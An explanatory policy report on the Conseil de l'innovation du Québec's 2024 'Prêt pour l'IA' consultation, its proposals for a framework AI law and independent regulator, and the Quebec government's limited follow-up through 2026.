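# "Prêt pour l'IA": the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's 2024 report on governing AI

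## Why did Quebec consult the public on AI in 2023, and how?

*Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI") is a report on how Quebec should govern artificial intelligence. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, an advisory body, submitted it to the provincial government in January 2024, after a consultation that began in spring 2023. The report's first recommendation is a framework law on AI, which would set principles, scope and powers and leave the detailed rules to later regulations.

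The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec normally works to promote innovation. When Forum IA Québec, a group formed in 2020 to coordinate the province's AI sector, joined it, the Conseil said their common aim was to drive innovation and entrepreneurship to multiply the economic and social benefits. Luc Sirois, the Conseil's director general and Quebec's chief innovator, directed the consultation. Sophie D'Amours, the rector of Université Laval, was the Conseil's president by April 2024 (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2024).

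AI experts and elected members of the different parties met on 12 April 2023, and on 27 April Pierre Fitzgibbon, then minister of the economy, innovation and energy, officially gave the Conseil its mandate. According to that day's release, *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie, 2023), the Conseil was to coordinate groups of experts, hold public forums, publish the results of both, and submit recommendations, possibly that autumn. Fitzgibbon promised an open and non-partisan dialogue, but not a law, and said the government would decide on next steps afterward.

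### The reasons given

Fitzgibbon justified the consultation by saying that AI was gradually reaching every sector of society, so its development and use needed guardrails. His office did not mention ChatGPT or any specific danger.

By June, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec was more specific. In its *Cahier de réflexion* (2023), the working paper for the experts, its staff noted that text generators such as ChatGPT had been in the headlines for months, regularly got facts wrong and could feed disinformation campaigns. They also cited older cases that didn't involve chatbots, including an anti-fraud system that a Dutch court had ruled illegal and prediction tools that treated some pupils, job applicants and defendants unfairly.

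The final report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024), gives the fullest account of why Quebec consulted the public. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022. In March 2023 many researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in the development of advanced AI systems, including Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal professor who is Quebec's best-known AI scientist. *Prêt pour l'IA* presents the April mandate as the government's response to such worries.

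Quebec also consulted the public because it had invested heavily in AI. By Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's figures, the province had put about C$800 million into AI since 2017, on top of C$500 million from the federal government. They counted some 475 companies developing AI applications in Quebec, and cited a ranking by the British firm Tortoise that placed it seventh in the world in AI and fifth in AI research. They also cited a PwC study, done before generative AI arrived, which estimated that wide adoption could raise Quebec's GDP by 15% by 2035. The consultation was therefore meant from the start to protect both people from AI and the public investment in it, and the ministry that commissioned the advice was also responsible for that investment.

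### The law that already applied

Quebec had no general AI statute in 2023, but existing laws applied to AI. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a survey prepared for the consultation, describes the framework as "fragmented" and relying mostly on general rules. Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms forbids discrimination by private parties as well as by the state, whether or not an algorithm is involved. Under the ordinary rules of civil liability, someone harmed by an AI system can sue, but must normally prove a fault, an injury and a causal link between them. Consumer and labour law apply too. A separate statute on information technology requires anyone who sets up a database of biometric measurements to declare it to the Commission d'accès à l'information, the privacy regulator, at least 60 days before it goes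 into service.

Law 25, Quebec's 2021 reform of its personal-information laws, came closest to a rule about AI as such. It added section 12.1 to the statute for private businesses and section 65.2 to the one for public bodies. Both sections took effect in September 2023, in the middle of the consultation, and they impose essentially the same duties. They apply when an organisation uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. The organisation must tell the person so, at the latest when it communicates the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose:

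- the personal information it used;
- the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters that led to it;
- the person's right to have that information corrected.

It must also give the person a chance to submit observations to a staff member who can review the decision.

The rule applies only to decisions made "exclusively" by automated means. It covers an insurer whose software rejects an applicant by itself, but not one whose employee considers the software's score before rejecting the applicant. The rule gives people a right to an explanation and a hearing, but not a right to opt out of automated treatment. The Conseil's survey lists the restrictive drafting of these provisions among the limits critics saw in Law 25 as it applies to AI, along with the law's weakness on collective privacy.

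Nobody knew how well the general rules would work, and no court had yet confirmed how they applied to an AI system. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy write that it is hard to prove that a complex and opaque system has violated someone's rights, and that the remedies for victims of algorithmic bias are unclear. It was also unsettled who, from developer to user, would be liable, and what professionals who relied on AI owed their clients.

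The federal government, meanwhile, had introduced Bill C-27 in 2022. Most of it concerned privacy, but its third part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have been Canada's first law on AI systems. Based on the federal power over international and interprovincial trade, the act would have set common requirements across Canada for the design, development and use of "high-impact" systems, a category to be defined by regulation. It would also have prohibited certain conduct that could seriously harm people or their interests. It exempted federal institutions, as well as products and activities under the authority of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. Parliament never passed the bill. Even if it had, the act would not have applied to a Quebec ministry using AI on citizens' files because, as Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy note, it covered neither public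 bodies nor private individuals.

### From six themes to a report

The Conseil and the economy ministry settled on six themes. The Conseil then chose 15 people to lead them. Its *Rapport d'activités final* (2024) lists these people and their organisations.

| Theme | Co-leads |
|---|---|
| Governance framework for AI | Sophie Larivière-Mantha (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, the engineers' professional order); Anne-Sophie Hulin (Université de Sherbrooke) |
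| Investment in research and the private sector | Rémi Quirion (Fonds de recherche du Québec); Julien Billot (Scale AI); Luc Vinet (IVADO) |
| Use of AI by the state | Kathy Malas (CISSS de la Montérégie-Ouest, a regional health body); Monique Brodeur (Conseil supérieur de l'éducation); Robert Luong (Hydro-Québec) |
| Work and employment | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin (CIRANO); Éric Gingras (Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a union federation) |
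| Other effects on society | Lyse Langlois (Obvia, an observatory on the social effects of AI); Jocelyn Maclure (Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie); Sophie Fallaha (CEIMIA, an AI centre in Montreal) |
| Quebec's international role | Valérie Pisano (Mila, the Quebec AI institute); Catherine Régis (Global Partnership on AI) |

Who led each theme matters when interpreting the results. A union leader co-led the theme on work and an ethicist co-led the one on society, but the three leads for the theme on public investment came from organisations that hand out or receive public money for research and AI, so they were unlikely to conclude that Quebec was spending too much.

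The Conseil and the co-leads chose nearly 250 experts for their knowledge of AI's technical or social side. Many were professors. Others came from unions, employers' groups, professional orders and regulators, and from Google, IBM and ServiceNow. The Conseil's researchers wrote background papers for the experts and asked ministries what they were already doing. More than a dozen ministries came to a workshop on the subject, and seven supplied lists of reports or projects.

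The experts met in 14 workshops between 9 June and 2 October 2023. Four of the themes had two rounds. Under the plan in the Conseil's working paper, experts would use the first round to describe problems and suggest proposals, and the second to correct factual errors, identify disagreements and ask how each proposal would affect different groups. The theme on effects on society had one workshop each on democracy, culture and the environment, while the theme on Quebec's international role had a single workshop. Interviews and smaller discussion groups supplemented the workshops.

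Anyone not on the list of experts could answer an online questionnaire from 8 June to 14 July. The Conseil advertised it in the newspapers *La Presse* and *Le Devoir*, and Sirois wrote an open letter in *La Presse*. The Conseil received 601 responses and kept 422 after discarding those that were incomplete, duplicated or submitted under a false name.

The public forum followed on 2 November at the Centre Mont-Royal in Montreal. It opened with a fable in the style of La Fontaine, written by ChatGPT, in which an owl persuades a fox that guiding a technology is not the same as condemning it. Experts then presented their preliminary recommendations theme by theme and took questions, and the audience could also comment in an online chat and on a digital wall. Fitzgibbon was scheduled to give the closing speech, on AI as a driver of innovation (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2023). About 250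 people attended in person, and the usual figure of about 1,500 participants counts registrations.

The forum came late in the process. The Conseil and the co-leads worked together on the recommendations on four sets of dates, and only one of these, 27 November, fell after the forum. There was also only one forum, although the original announcement had mentioned more than one. At the forum, members of the public could react to nearly finished proposals but had little chance to change their direction. The summer questionnaire had given them a better opportunity to do so.

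At the launch, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec expected to finish by the end of autumn. It delivered the report in January 2024 and published it on 5 February, the date given in *Ready for AI* (2024), an English summary by the law firm BLG.

### What the questionnaire can and cannot support

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023) found that 68% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives within five years, while 21% expected a negative one.

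Respondents' views on regulation are harder to interpret. Asked which approach the government should favour, 34.8% chose legal liability for AI applications, more than chose any other option, including regulating applications by their level of risk. Another 14.5% chose audits, and 14.2% chose standards with certification. Yet on the next question, about how to reduce risks, 52.4% wanted the government to identify potentially risky applications and regulate them according to the severity of the risk, without banning them outright. The two answers are compatible, since a law can set stricter duties for riskier applications and also make developers pay for harm, and many respondents wrote that the approaches could be combined. But quoting only the second result would make support for risk-based regulation look firmer than it was.

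Some 89% of respondents had a university degree, against 34% of the general population. Most called themselves specialists, 29% in AI and 53% in some other field. About 23% answered for an organisation. The Conseil saw contributions surge after SODEC, the province's cultural funding agency, announced the call, which helps explain why copyright comes up so often in the comments. Respondents had seen the call and chosen to fill in a long form, and the Conseil's analysts said the sample was not representative and did not reflect public opinion. They had wanted informed arguments more than a poll, and they received close to 100,000 words.

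Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy use the word "consensus" in two ways. They report a "strong consensus" in the consultation on the principle of transparency, for example that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. That is plausible as a description of the people who took part. They also call the whole exercise a crucial step towards defining a solid consensus on AI's future in Quebec, which is a hope about everybody else. The Conseil's account of its method describes discussion and synthesis with the co-leads and mentions no vote on the recommendations. Even among the respondents who favoured graded regulation, the Conseil's analysts found it hard to identify a consensus beyond statements of principle. The agreement behind the report is best understood as agreement among invited experts and interested volunteers, and it is firmer on principles than on the rules that would carry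 them out.

The finished report has five areas of action, listed here with the verbs Obvia (2024) uses for them: regulation (govern), adapting institutions to social change (anticipate), education (train), research and business (propel), and the state's own use of AI (position). Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy set out 12 main recommendations (RP-1 to RP-12) and 25 complementary ones (RC-1 to RC-25) across these areas and a short conclusion.

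## What AI law and regulator did the report propose?

RP-1, the first of the 12 main recommendations, asks the government to start work without delay on a framework law for the development and deployment of AI in society. RP-2 asks it to entrust that law to an authority independent of the executive, which would apply it and have the power to recommend and draw up regulations under it. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argue for both in the report's first chapter. (Page 11 prints a different recommendation, on labour law, under the number RP-1 by mistake. The correct text is on page 12.)

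RP-1 sets no date for a bill. Much of the chapter comes from the committee of experts on the governance theme, whose own report the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec published separately. The committee wanted work to begin at once but warned against improvised half-measures. It said it had not worked out the contents of a law in detail, partly because of a tight summer schedule.

RC-1 gives the framework four aims: democratic roots, priority to protecting Quebecers and their communities, responsible innovation, and agile governance through a network of regulators. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy borrow an example from the business scholar Michael Porter to show that protection and innovation can go together. Dutch rules on farm chemicals pushed flower growers to build closed greenhouses, where flowers grow in water and rock wool and need less pesticide. A well-made rule can therefore spur invention,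 but whether an AI law would do so depends on how well it is made.

### The gaps in existing law

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy add copyright to the problems of proof and liability that already troubled lawyers in 2023. Generative AI has disrupted copyright because developers train it on huge amounts of material without the owners' consent. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also say that evidence law and competition law become harder to apply when nobody can explain how a system reached its result. A Quebec statute could do little about copyright, which is a federal matter.

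In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's file, the expert committee listed problems closer to what the province could fix. Several members pointed out that even after Law 25, Quebec's personal-information rules did not limit the use of sensitive information for profiling, regulate the quality of training data or how developers extract data, or set standards for the people who design AI systems.

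The committee decided against leaving these matters to Quebec's courts because case law develops slowly and unevenly, and because judges would end up making choices that belong to elected politicians. It also thought technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would not be enough, because they are usually voluntary and industry dominates the drafting. The committee still wanted standards to support the law, and suggested presuming that an organisation complies with the law if it follows a standard at least as demanding as the law.

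### Scope and principles

The law would apply to public bodies, private organisations and individuals that develop, distribute or use AI. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy cite this breadth as an argument for a Quebec law, since the federal bill left out public bodies and individuals. The law would set out guiding principles, a graded approach to risk, and the regulator's powers. Regulations, written sector by sector where necessary, would then set minimum criteria for AI systems and duties to identify, assess and reduce their risks.

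The principles would come largely from the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which experts and citizens developed in 2017 and 2018. Its ten principles are well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, inclusion of diversity, prudence, responsibility, and sustainable development. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy credit the declaration with strongly influencing UNESCO's and the OECD's later recommendations on AI. They also acknowledge that officials and companies see the difficulty of putting it into practice as one of its main weaknesses. A principle such as solidarity does not specify what a software firm must do. They point to a prototype code of ethics as a way to turn principles into duties. Researchers and professional orders wrote it for health and human-relations professions by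 drafting specific amendments to existing codes.

RC-2 would make transparency one of the law's guiding principles. Here the Conseil added to its model, the Declaration, which does not include transparency among its ten headings, although the UNESCO and OECD lists both do. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest that anyone receiving a service from a public body or a company could have a legal right to be told explicitly that they are interacting with an AI system. They also regard mandatory labels on AI-generated content as a key defence against deepfakes. The public-service union SFPQ soon cited the transparency principle in *Considérations sur l'arrêté 2024-01 du ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique*, when it demanded the greatest possible transparency about AI in the public administration.

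### Four levels of risk

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy would generally regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the same technology can be used to book a restaurant table or watch a crowd. Their proposed scale closely follows the European Union's.

| Level | Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Outright ban | Surveillance of a population; manipulation of children or vulnerable people; scoring citizens on their behaviour |
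| High | Binding rules | Biometric identification in regulated sectors such as aviation or health; management of infrastructure |
| Limited | Minimum standards of transparency | An online chatbot, which customers should know is not a person |
| Minimal or none | No particular control | Restaurant bookings; software that sorts products coming off an assembly line |

The scale doesn't work for foundation models, which have no single use. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy name GPT-3, LLaMA and DALL-E as examples, and put possible future "general AI" in the same group. They write that such systems could need specific rules as a precaution against a loss of control.

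The expert committee explains the exception more fully in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's file. Errors and biases in a foundation model carry over into every application companies build on it. If enough people rely on the same model, they may all act the same way at once, which in finance could destabilise the economy. These models also show abilities their designers did not plan and could not easily foresee. On the loss of control, the committee cites a blog post by Yoshua Bengio on how harmful AIs might arise but does not restate its argument.

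This part of the report is the closest to the worries behind the 2023 call for a pause, but it is one of the least detailed. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy don't say how large or capable a model would have to be to count, or list what its developer would have to do. The committee mentions one duty for generative AI, to tell users that they are exposed to it, which helps against deception but does nothing to keep a powerful system under control.

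### One case: software that detects burnout

One risky use that Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy describe is software that infers from screen captures whether a worker has, or may soon have, burnout or a mental illness. They call it very risky because existing algorithms are imprecise and misuse of the result could devastate the worker's life.

*Prêt pour l'IA* does not assign a risk level to a tool for determining a worker's mental health, but "high" fits best. According to the report, a voluntary code of conduct suits software for optimising work schedules far better than it suits such a tool. That implies binding rules for the tool, though the report does not ask for a ban. Some of the committee's experts proposed criteria that lead to the same level: the worker cannot escape the system's results, the employer holds most of the power, and the damage is hard to undo. An employer who ran the tool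 constantly on a whole workforce might come close to the banned category of surveillance.

If a Montreal firm sold the tool to a Quebec employer, the law would cover the firm as developer and the employer as user. Regulations could require both to assess and reduce the risks, and could require an audit of the tool's accuracy and impartiality against a recognised standard before the employer installed it. If a worker complained, the authority could inspect, draw on the expertise of the privacy regulator and the human rights commission, and impose a penalty. In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's file, the committee also proposes letting the authority order the product withdrawn from the market or the model destroyed.

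Under Law 25, the worker has much less protection, because a manager who looks at the score before acting does not have to explain the decision.

The proposed right to be told about AI use would also not cover the employee under observation in this case, as Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy word it. Their version applies to people who interact with AI while receiving a service. The committee's version would cover the employee, because it requires disclosure whenever the use of AI affects someone's rights.

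### The regulator

The authority would inspect, check compliance, certify, handle complaints, impose administrative penalties and draft regulations. It would also follow the technology, educate the public and help organisations meet their obligations. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy want it to be independent of the executive mainly so that it could quickly move a use of AI from one risk level to another as systems grew more capable.

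*Prêt pour l'IA* offers two Quebec bodies as models. The AMF, the financial regulator, applies many statutes on insurers, securities, credit assessment and other matters. Several of them give it specific rule-making powers, so it is a precedent for delegating rules to an expert body. The Office des professions oversees the professions under the Professional Code, which is a precedent for combining a general framework law with more specific statutes, in this case 25.

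The authority would direct the AI work of existing regulators without replacing them. It would help them update their rules and support their investigations, while relying on their knowledge of their own fields. For example, it might join the Quebec and federal privacy regulators in investigating a company whose AI system had intruded on people's privacy. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy list 17 bodies, two of them federal, that had begun work on AI and might join a network.

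The regulator could also run regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product on a small scale and for a limited time, under supervision and exempt from certain rules. The regulator also learns whether its rules make sense. Canada's securities regulators already run sandboxes for financial technology.

The experts agreed that Quebec needed such a body but disagreed on its design. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's file, some worried about the cost, duplication of federal institutions, and the paperwork a network generates. The committee wanted the authority to keep inspection, complaints and penalties completely separate, which would protect the people it investigates but require more staff. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy list the same three functions without calling for their separation.

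### Can Quebec legislate, and would its law overlap with others?

The constitutional argument comes from Benoît Pelletier, a law professor and former Quebec minister who took part in the expert committee's work. Writing in Policy Options in September 2023, he called AI a "dual aspect" matter, meaning that both levels of government may legislate on it. Ottawa can rely on its powers over trade and commerce and over criminal law, and the provinces can rely on theirs over property, civil rights and local matters.

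Pelletier also responded to two arguments for exclusive federal control. The first relies on Parliament's residual power over subjects that the constitution assigns to nobody. He replied that AI is a bundle of existing federal and provincial subjects rather than a new one. The second treats AI as a matter of national concern. The Supreme Court requires such a matter to have "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility", which Pelletier thought AI lacked. It also requires proof that the provinces are unable to act. He found Bill C-27 "very timid" on AI and believed it left the provinces plenty of room to act.

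This is a strong case for Quebec's power to pass some AI law, but not for every part of the one proposed. Aviation, one of the report's examples of a high-risk sector, is a federal responsibility in Canada, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not explain how a provincial regulator would deal with it. The Conseil du patronat du Québec's *Consultation sur la transformation des milieux de travail par le numérique* (2025), a brief by the province's main employers' group, notes that many digital platforms have their head offices outside Quebec. Many developers of foundation models do too, which may weaken any Quebec rule.

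Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy respond to the question of overlap by saying that Quebec should harmonise its law with federal and international rules without copying them. The law should not contradict those rules but may go further. BLG praised the Conseil's rigour but warned that another bill would create interoperability problems with those already under study elsewhere. The employers' brief made a similar point about Quebec companies that export to Europe and must already follow the EU's AI Act.

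The federal part of this objection is now much weaker. *Trouver le juste équilibre*, by the law firm Osler, reports that the proposed federal AI act failed in 2025 and that Canada regulates AI through a mix of sectoral and general laws. A Quebec law would therefore not duplicate a general federal AI act, but companies could face different rules in each province. The union federation CSQ (2025), whose president had co-led the consultation's theme on work, asked the federal parties that April for a Canadian framework law.

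### The burden on small firms

Quebec's AI sector consists mostly of small and medium-sized businesses, and many said they were already struggling to comply with the new privacy rules. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy would limit the burden by tying duties to risk, adjusting penalties to company size, and helping small firms meet any new requirements. They also argue that clear rules help businesses decide where to invest. Obvia's *Le Québec se positionne à l'égard de l'IA* (2024) includes a Quebec law among its key messages, also for the sake of legal certainty, and likewise insists on help for small firms. Obvia was a leading participant in the consultation, so its support for a law does not come from an outside observer.

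The Conseil du patronat du Québec, an employers' group, disagreed. In its brief to a labour-ministry consultation, it asked the government to simplify and adapt existing laws instead of adding laws specific to AI. It listed recent statutes on workplace safety, language and personal information that had made running a business more burdensome, and argued that technology can make a law outdated before it takes effect. The consultation was about labour law, not RP-1, but the group's preference covers AI laws in general.

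The objection about speed is weaker against this proposal than against an ordinary statute, because the Conseil wanted an independent regulator so that the detailed rules could change quickly. The objection about cost is stronger, because nobody had estimated what an audit or a certificate would cost a company with 20 employees, and the expert committee itself had warned that certification can be expensive and complex for small organisations.

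The employers also cited Obvia's researchers, paraphrasing them in the brief as saying that responsible governance of AI comes through ethical reflection and not regulation. That is hard to reconcile with Obvia's own call for a law.

### A regulator that writes its own rules

Letting an unelected body make rules raises a problem of accountability. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy propose that the authority consult interested groups and citizens on every draft regulation, and suggest that the law could provide for a periodic review of its mandate. RC-3 adds a permanent forum for AI companies and researchers, regulators and civil society, which the authority might run. It would be modelled on the consultation forum of Quebec's health and welfare commissioner, in which 18 citizens and 9 experts serve three-year terms and meet three to five times a year. RC-4 calls for training provincial and municipal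 officials and regulators' staff. The National Assembly could also assign AI policy to an existing committee or create an all-party group on the British model.

These measures let people give their views but not block decisions. In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's file, the expert committee had criticised Bill C-27 for leaving so much to regulations that it removed democratic control, but the Quebec scheme also leaves a great deal to regulations. The committee defended this on the grounds that the executive alone would write the regulations under C-27, while Quebec's authority would be independent and would have to consult. It also wanted the legislature to review the law, the regulations and the authority's decisions at regular intervals, which is a firmer check than the optional review of the mandate in the final report.

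The union federation CSN raised the same problem on behalf of workers. It broadly welcomed the recommendations on the day the Conseil published the report, and asked for a law as soon as possible. But its president, Caroline Senneville, said that how the authority applied the law would matter most. She wanted unions to share in those decisions, and also favoured a right to a human decision like the one in European data-protection law. The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2024) welcomed the report too, but its president had co-led the governance theme, so its support was not fully independent.

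### Who decides what is risky?

The scheme depends on sorting uses by risk correctly, which Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy concede will be hard. Nobody can foresee every risk, and even known risks are hard to measure. The risk level also depends on how people use a tool, not only on what it does. For example, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest that preliminary screening for skin cancer is less dangerous than diagnosis by generative AI. That is reasonable if a doctor checks the results, but a patient whom the system wrongly clears could die if they then see no doctor.

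Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's remedy is to let the regulator revise the classification over time. The expert committee also wanted the statute to contain criteria and a method for revising them, which would give companies and courts a basis for their arguments. It also noted law professor Teresa Scassa's deeper criticism that once a regulator treats algorithmic bias as a normal risk of the technology, it may come to weigh that bias against economic benefits and accept harm that a rights-based law would forbid. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy omit this criticism. They recommend looking at the American *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which starts from the protections people need, but they do not explain how to combine the two approaches.

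### What the Conseil left open

The Conseil did not decide whether the regulator should be a new body. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy refer to an authority "chosen or created", and mention Spain, which set up a new agency in August 2023, and France, which was considering giving the task to its existing privacy regulator. It is also unclear who would have the final say on regulations. RP-2 refers to a power to recommend and draft them, and the chapter refers to delegating the rule-making power "in part at least", so a minister might still have to approve them.

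The final list of principles would come after a wider public discussion, and regulations would specify who may carry out audits and when. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy want penalties that deter, but give no amounts. They leave the regulator's budget to further study.

The most surprising omission is the victims of AI, since uncertainty about their remedies was one reason for having a law. The expert committee had proposed a right to object, even for people a system did not directly affect; a lighter or reversed burden of proof; and recognition of harm to groups as well as individuals. It had also suggested looking at public support for legal challenges. The report's chapter on the law contains none of these proposals.

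## What has the government done since, and is there an AI law?

Quebec has no general AI law as of December 2026. Since the Conseil's report, the government has made rules for its own use of AI. They came from the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN), which oversaw AI in the public administration until a new government began to dismantle the ministry in autumn 2026.

### Declarations, but no public register

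Éric Caire, then the minister in charge of the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN), first responded on 29 February 2024, less than four weeks after the Conseil published its report. In the MCN's *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique accessible* (2024), he required public bodies to declare every information asset, project or other initiative that uses AI, and to follow any AI recommendation or framework the ministry issued. He also presented a new centre of expertise in AI, analytics and automation, partly in response to the Conseil's call for better digital skills among public employees.

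The Conseil had proposed a public register of the AI systems deployed in the administration. Caire offered the duty to declare in response, which is broader in one way because it also covers projects that may never go into service. But he did not promise to publish the declarations, and none of the measures the MCN later announced for 2024–2026 would create a register. The number of declared projects became public in August 2026 because an official gave it to a reporter. As far as the ministry's documents show, Quebec has internal reporting but no public register, so a patient cannot look up whether a hospital uses AI to manage admissions.

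Luc Sirois, the Conseil's director general, praised Caire's leadership in the same release. The recommendations Caire said he was answering all concerned the state's own use of AI, and he did not mention the framework law.

### The first statement of principles

On 27 June 2024 Caire signed the order that the Gazette officielle du Québec published as *Arrêté numéro 2024-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024). It contains ten principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies:

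- respect for people and the rule of law
- inclusion and equity
- reliability and robustness
- security
- efficiency, effectiveness and relevance
- sustainability
- transparency
- explainability
- responsibility
- competence of staff

The legal basis for the order is the statute that governs public bodies' information technology, which lets the minister set "orientations" on principles and practices. The order therefore applies to the ministries, agencies and other organisations covered by that statute. It affects private companies only as suppliers, because public bodies must make sure that their partners and contractors respect the principles too. The principles apply from a system's planning until its retirement, in proportion to the risks and expected benefits.

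The government can audit compliance under a section of the statute that the order cites, but the order sets no penalty and gives citizens no way to complain. The Conseil had wanted a regulator independent of the executive that could handle complaints and punish violations. Under the order, a minister writes the rules and the government checks whether its own organisations follow them.

### The key measures for 2024–2026

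The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025) added a second set of measures to the Integration Strategy, Quebec's 2021–2026 plan for bringing AI into its public administration. The ministry said the measures reflected the Conseil's recommendations, the needs of public bodies and good practice outside Quebec. Most are practical: a laboratory for testing AI, a training strategy for staff, a study of which public-sector jobs will change, tools for estimating environmental impact, and more AI products in the catalogue from which public bodies can buy without a call for tenders.

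Two of the measures would do more to protect citizens. The first would require public bodies to clearly identify services that use AI, and any images, video and audio they make with generative AI. This would go further than Law 25 in one respect, because it would also cover services that use AI without leaving the whole decision to it. In the second, the government promised a directive on roles, responsibilities and automated decisions, and a tool for assessing a system's risks and impacts. It gave no date, and the ministry's December 2025 statement of principles mentions neither the directive nor the tool.

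The ministry also postponed its own consultation of citizens about AI in public services, on the grounds that the Conseil had just led a public reflection on AI. It planned to consult them later, to complement the Conseil's work. But the Conseil's questionnaire had not reached a representative sample, so the delay left a gap in what the government knew about the people who use its services.

### The statement now in force

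A new order of 3 December 2025 replaced the 2024 statement with the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The new statement keeps the ten principles, with changes, and adds two.

The first new principle is human autonomy and supervision. It is aimed especially at "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Public bodies must make sure people keep an active role in supervision and decisions and can step in or stop the system, to avoid any loss of control. The ministry suggests human approval before critical actions, emergency stops and real-time monitoring. The principle is more concrete about loss of control than *Prêt pour l'IA*, but it binds only the public bodies that use such systems, not the companies that build them.

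The second is digital sovereignty. Public bodies must try to depend less on foreign suppliers and keep as much control as possible over models, data and the computers that host them. Where possible, they should favour Quebec or other Canadian suppliers whose products run in Quebec.

The ministry also rewrote some of the older principles. In 2024, using AI only "entailed" a responsibility. Since December 2025, public bodies remain fully responsible for everything their AI systems decide or do, even when the systems act autonomously, which makes it harder for them to blame the software or its supplier. The transparency principle became less demanding, because public bodies now only have to tell people that they use a system, whereas before they had to explain its nature and scope and tell people when they were using it.

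Each principle comes with an example of how a body "may" show that it complies. This flexibility suits organisations as different as a museum and a hospital, but it gives an auditor few firm requirements to check. For instance, a body can satisfy the sustainability principle by assessing a project's environmental impact and showing that it took the result into account, but the statement sets no limit on that impact.

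### 434 projects and an abandoned chatbot

By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects, according to Jonathan Kelly, the MCN's assistant deputy minister for partnerships and AI. He gave the figures to the news agency La Presse Canadienne (*L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA*, L'Écho de Laval, 2026). The projects vary widely in size and include image processing, automation, planning, prediction and decision support. His figures don't show how many projects are in service or how risky they are.

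One of Kelly's examples is an assistant that helps call-centre employees answer citizens' questions faster. If it handles personal information, the public body using it must assess its effects on privacy. To follow the 2025 statement, the body could also get a written opinion from its head of information security, show in its business case that AI improves the process, and train the employees first. If it hosted sensitive data outside the state's data centres, it would have to justify the choice.

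It is less clear whether the employee would have to tell the caller about the AI. The transparency principle requires public bodies to inform citizens when they use such systems, but the ministry's example is a visual notice for digital services and government communications, neither of which covers a call with a human employee. For AI tools that staff use in their work, the key measures include only a promise of "attention".

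The government has not given the public a chatbot. In February 2024 Caire announced trials of three prototypes. One was a generative AI chatbot for the government's open-data site, and the other two were meant to speed up employees' insurance forms and invoice processing. La Presse Canadienne obtained an internal note from November 2024 through an access-to-information request and reported on it in L'Écho de Laval (2026). According to the note, the chatbot had trouble with the flow of conversation, complex requests, errors and delays, and officials judged the products on the market immature. The government then dropped its plan for a chatbot on Québec.ca, its main website.

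In the La Presse Canadienne interview that L'Écho de Laval carried, Kelly said the error rate had been too high. The government decided to improve such tools internally first, and Kelly gave no date for a public version. Dropping the chatbot was consistent with the reliability principle. But the trial used 2024 technology, so its error rate is a poor guide to what a chatbot could do in 2026.

### No AI bill found

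A search of news coverage found no AI bill in Quebec, from the government or a private member, in the 43rd legislature or in the 44th, which voters elected on 5 October 2026. News outlets would almost certainly have covered a government bill, but they might have missed a private member's bill. Several parties were still promising a regulatory framework for AI during the 2026 election campaign, which also suggests that there had been no such bill.

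In RP-12, the Conseil recommended that the government set up a transitional steering committee within three months. Caire did not mention it in his February 2024 response, and the key measures do not include it. There is no sign that the government created it.

The closest response to RP-1 from the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN) is measure 7.1 of its key measures, which provides for work on a legal framework suited to the development and deployment of AI. The ministry would continue to analyse existing law, take account of the AI laws that other governments had recently passed, and then, "if required", begin work on proposals to adapt Quebec's laws. In this measure, the ministry neither accepts nor rejects a framework law. It marked the measure as a continuation of one from 2021–2023, so it had started this work before the Conseil made its recommendations.

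### Why the delay?

The only reason the ministry gives, in the same measure, is that the analysis must continue because knowledge of AI's effects on different areas of law keeps changing. That knowledge does keep changing, but this would justify waiting indefinitely, and the Conseil had proposed a regulator partly so that the detailed rules could keep up with such changes.

Other explanations, such as political turnover, are inferences. Christine Fréchette replaced François Legault as premier on 15 April 2026, according to *Coups d'œil parlementaires* by Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues (2026) of the National Assembly's library. The lieutenant-governor had ended the legislative session a week earlier, and the next one opened on 5 May, which left little time for a new law before the October election. But turnover does not explain the previous two years, when Legault was premier throughout.

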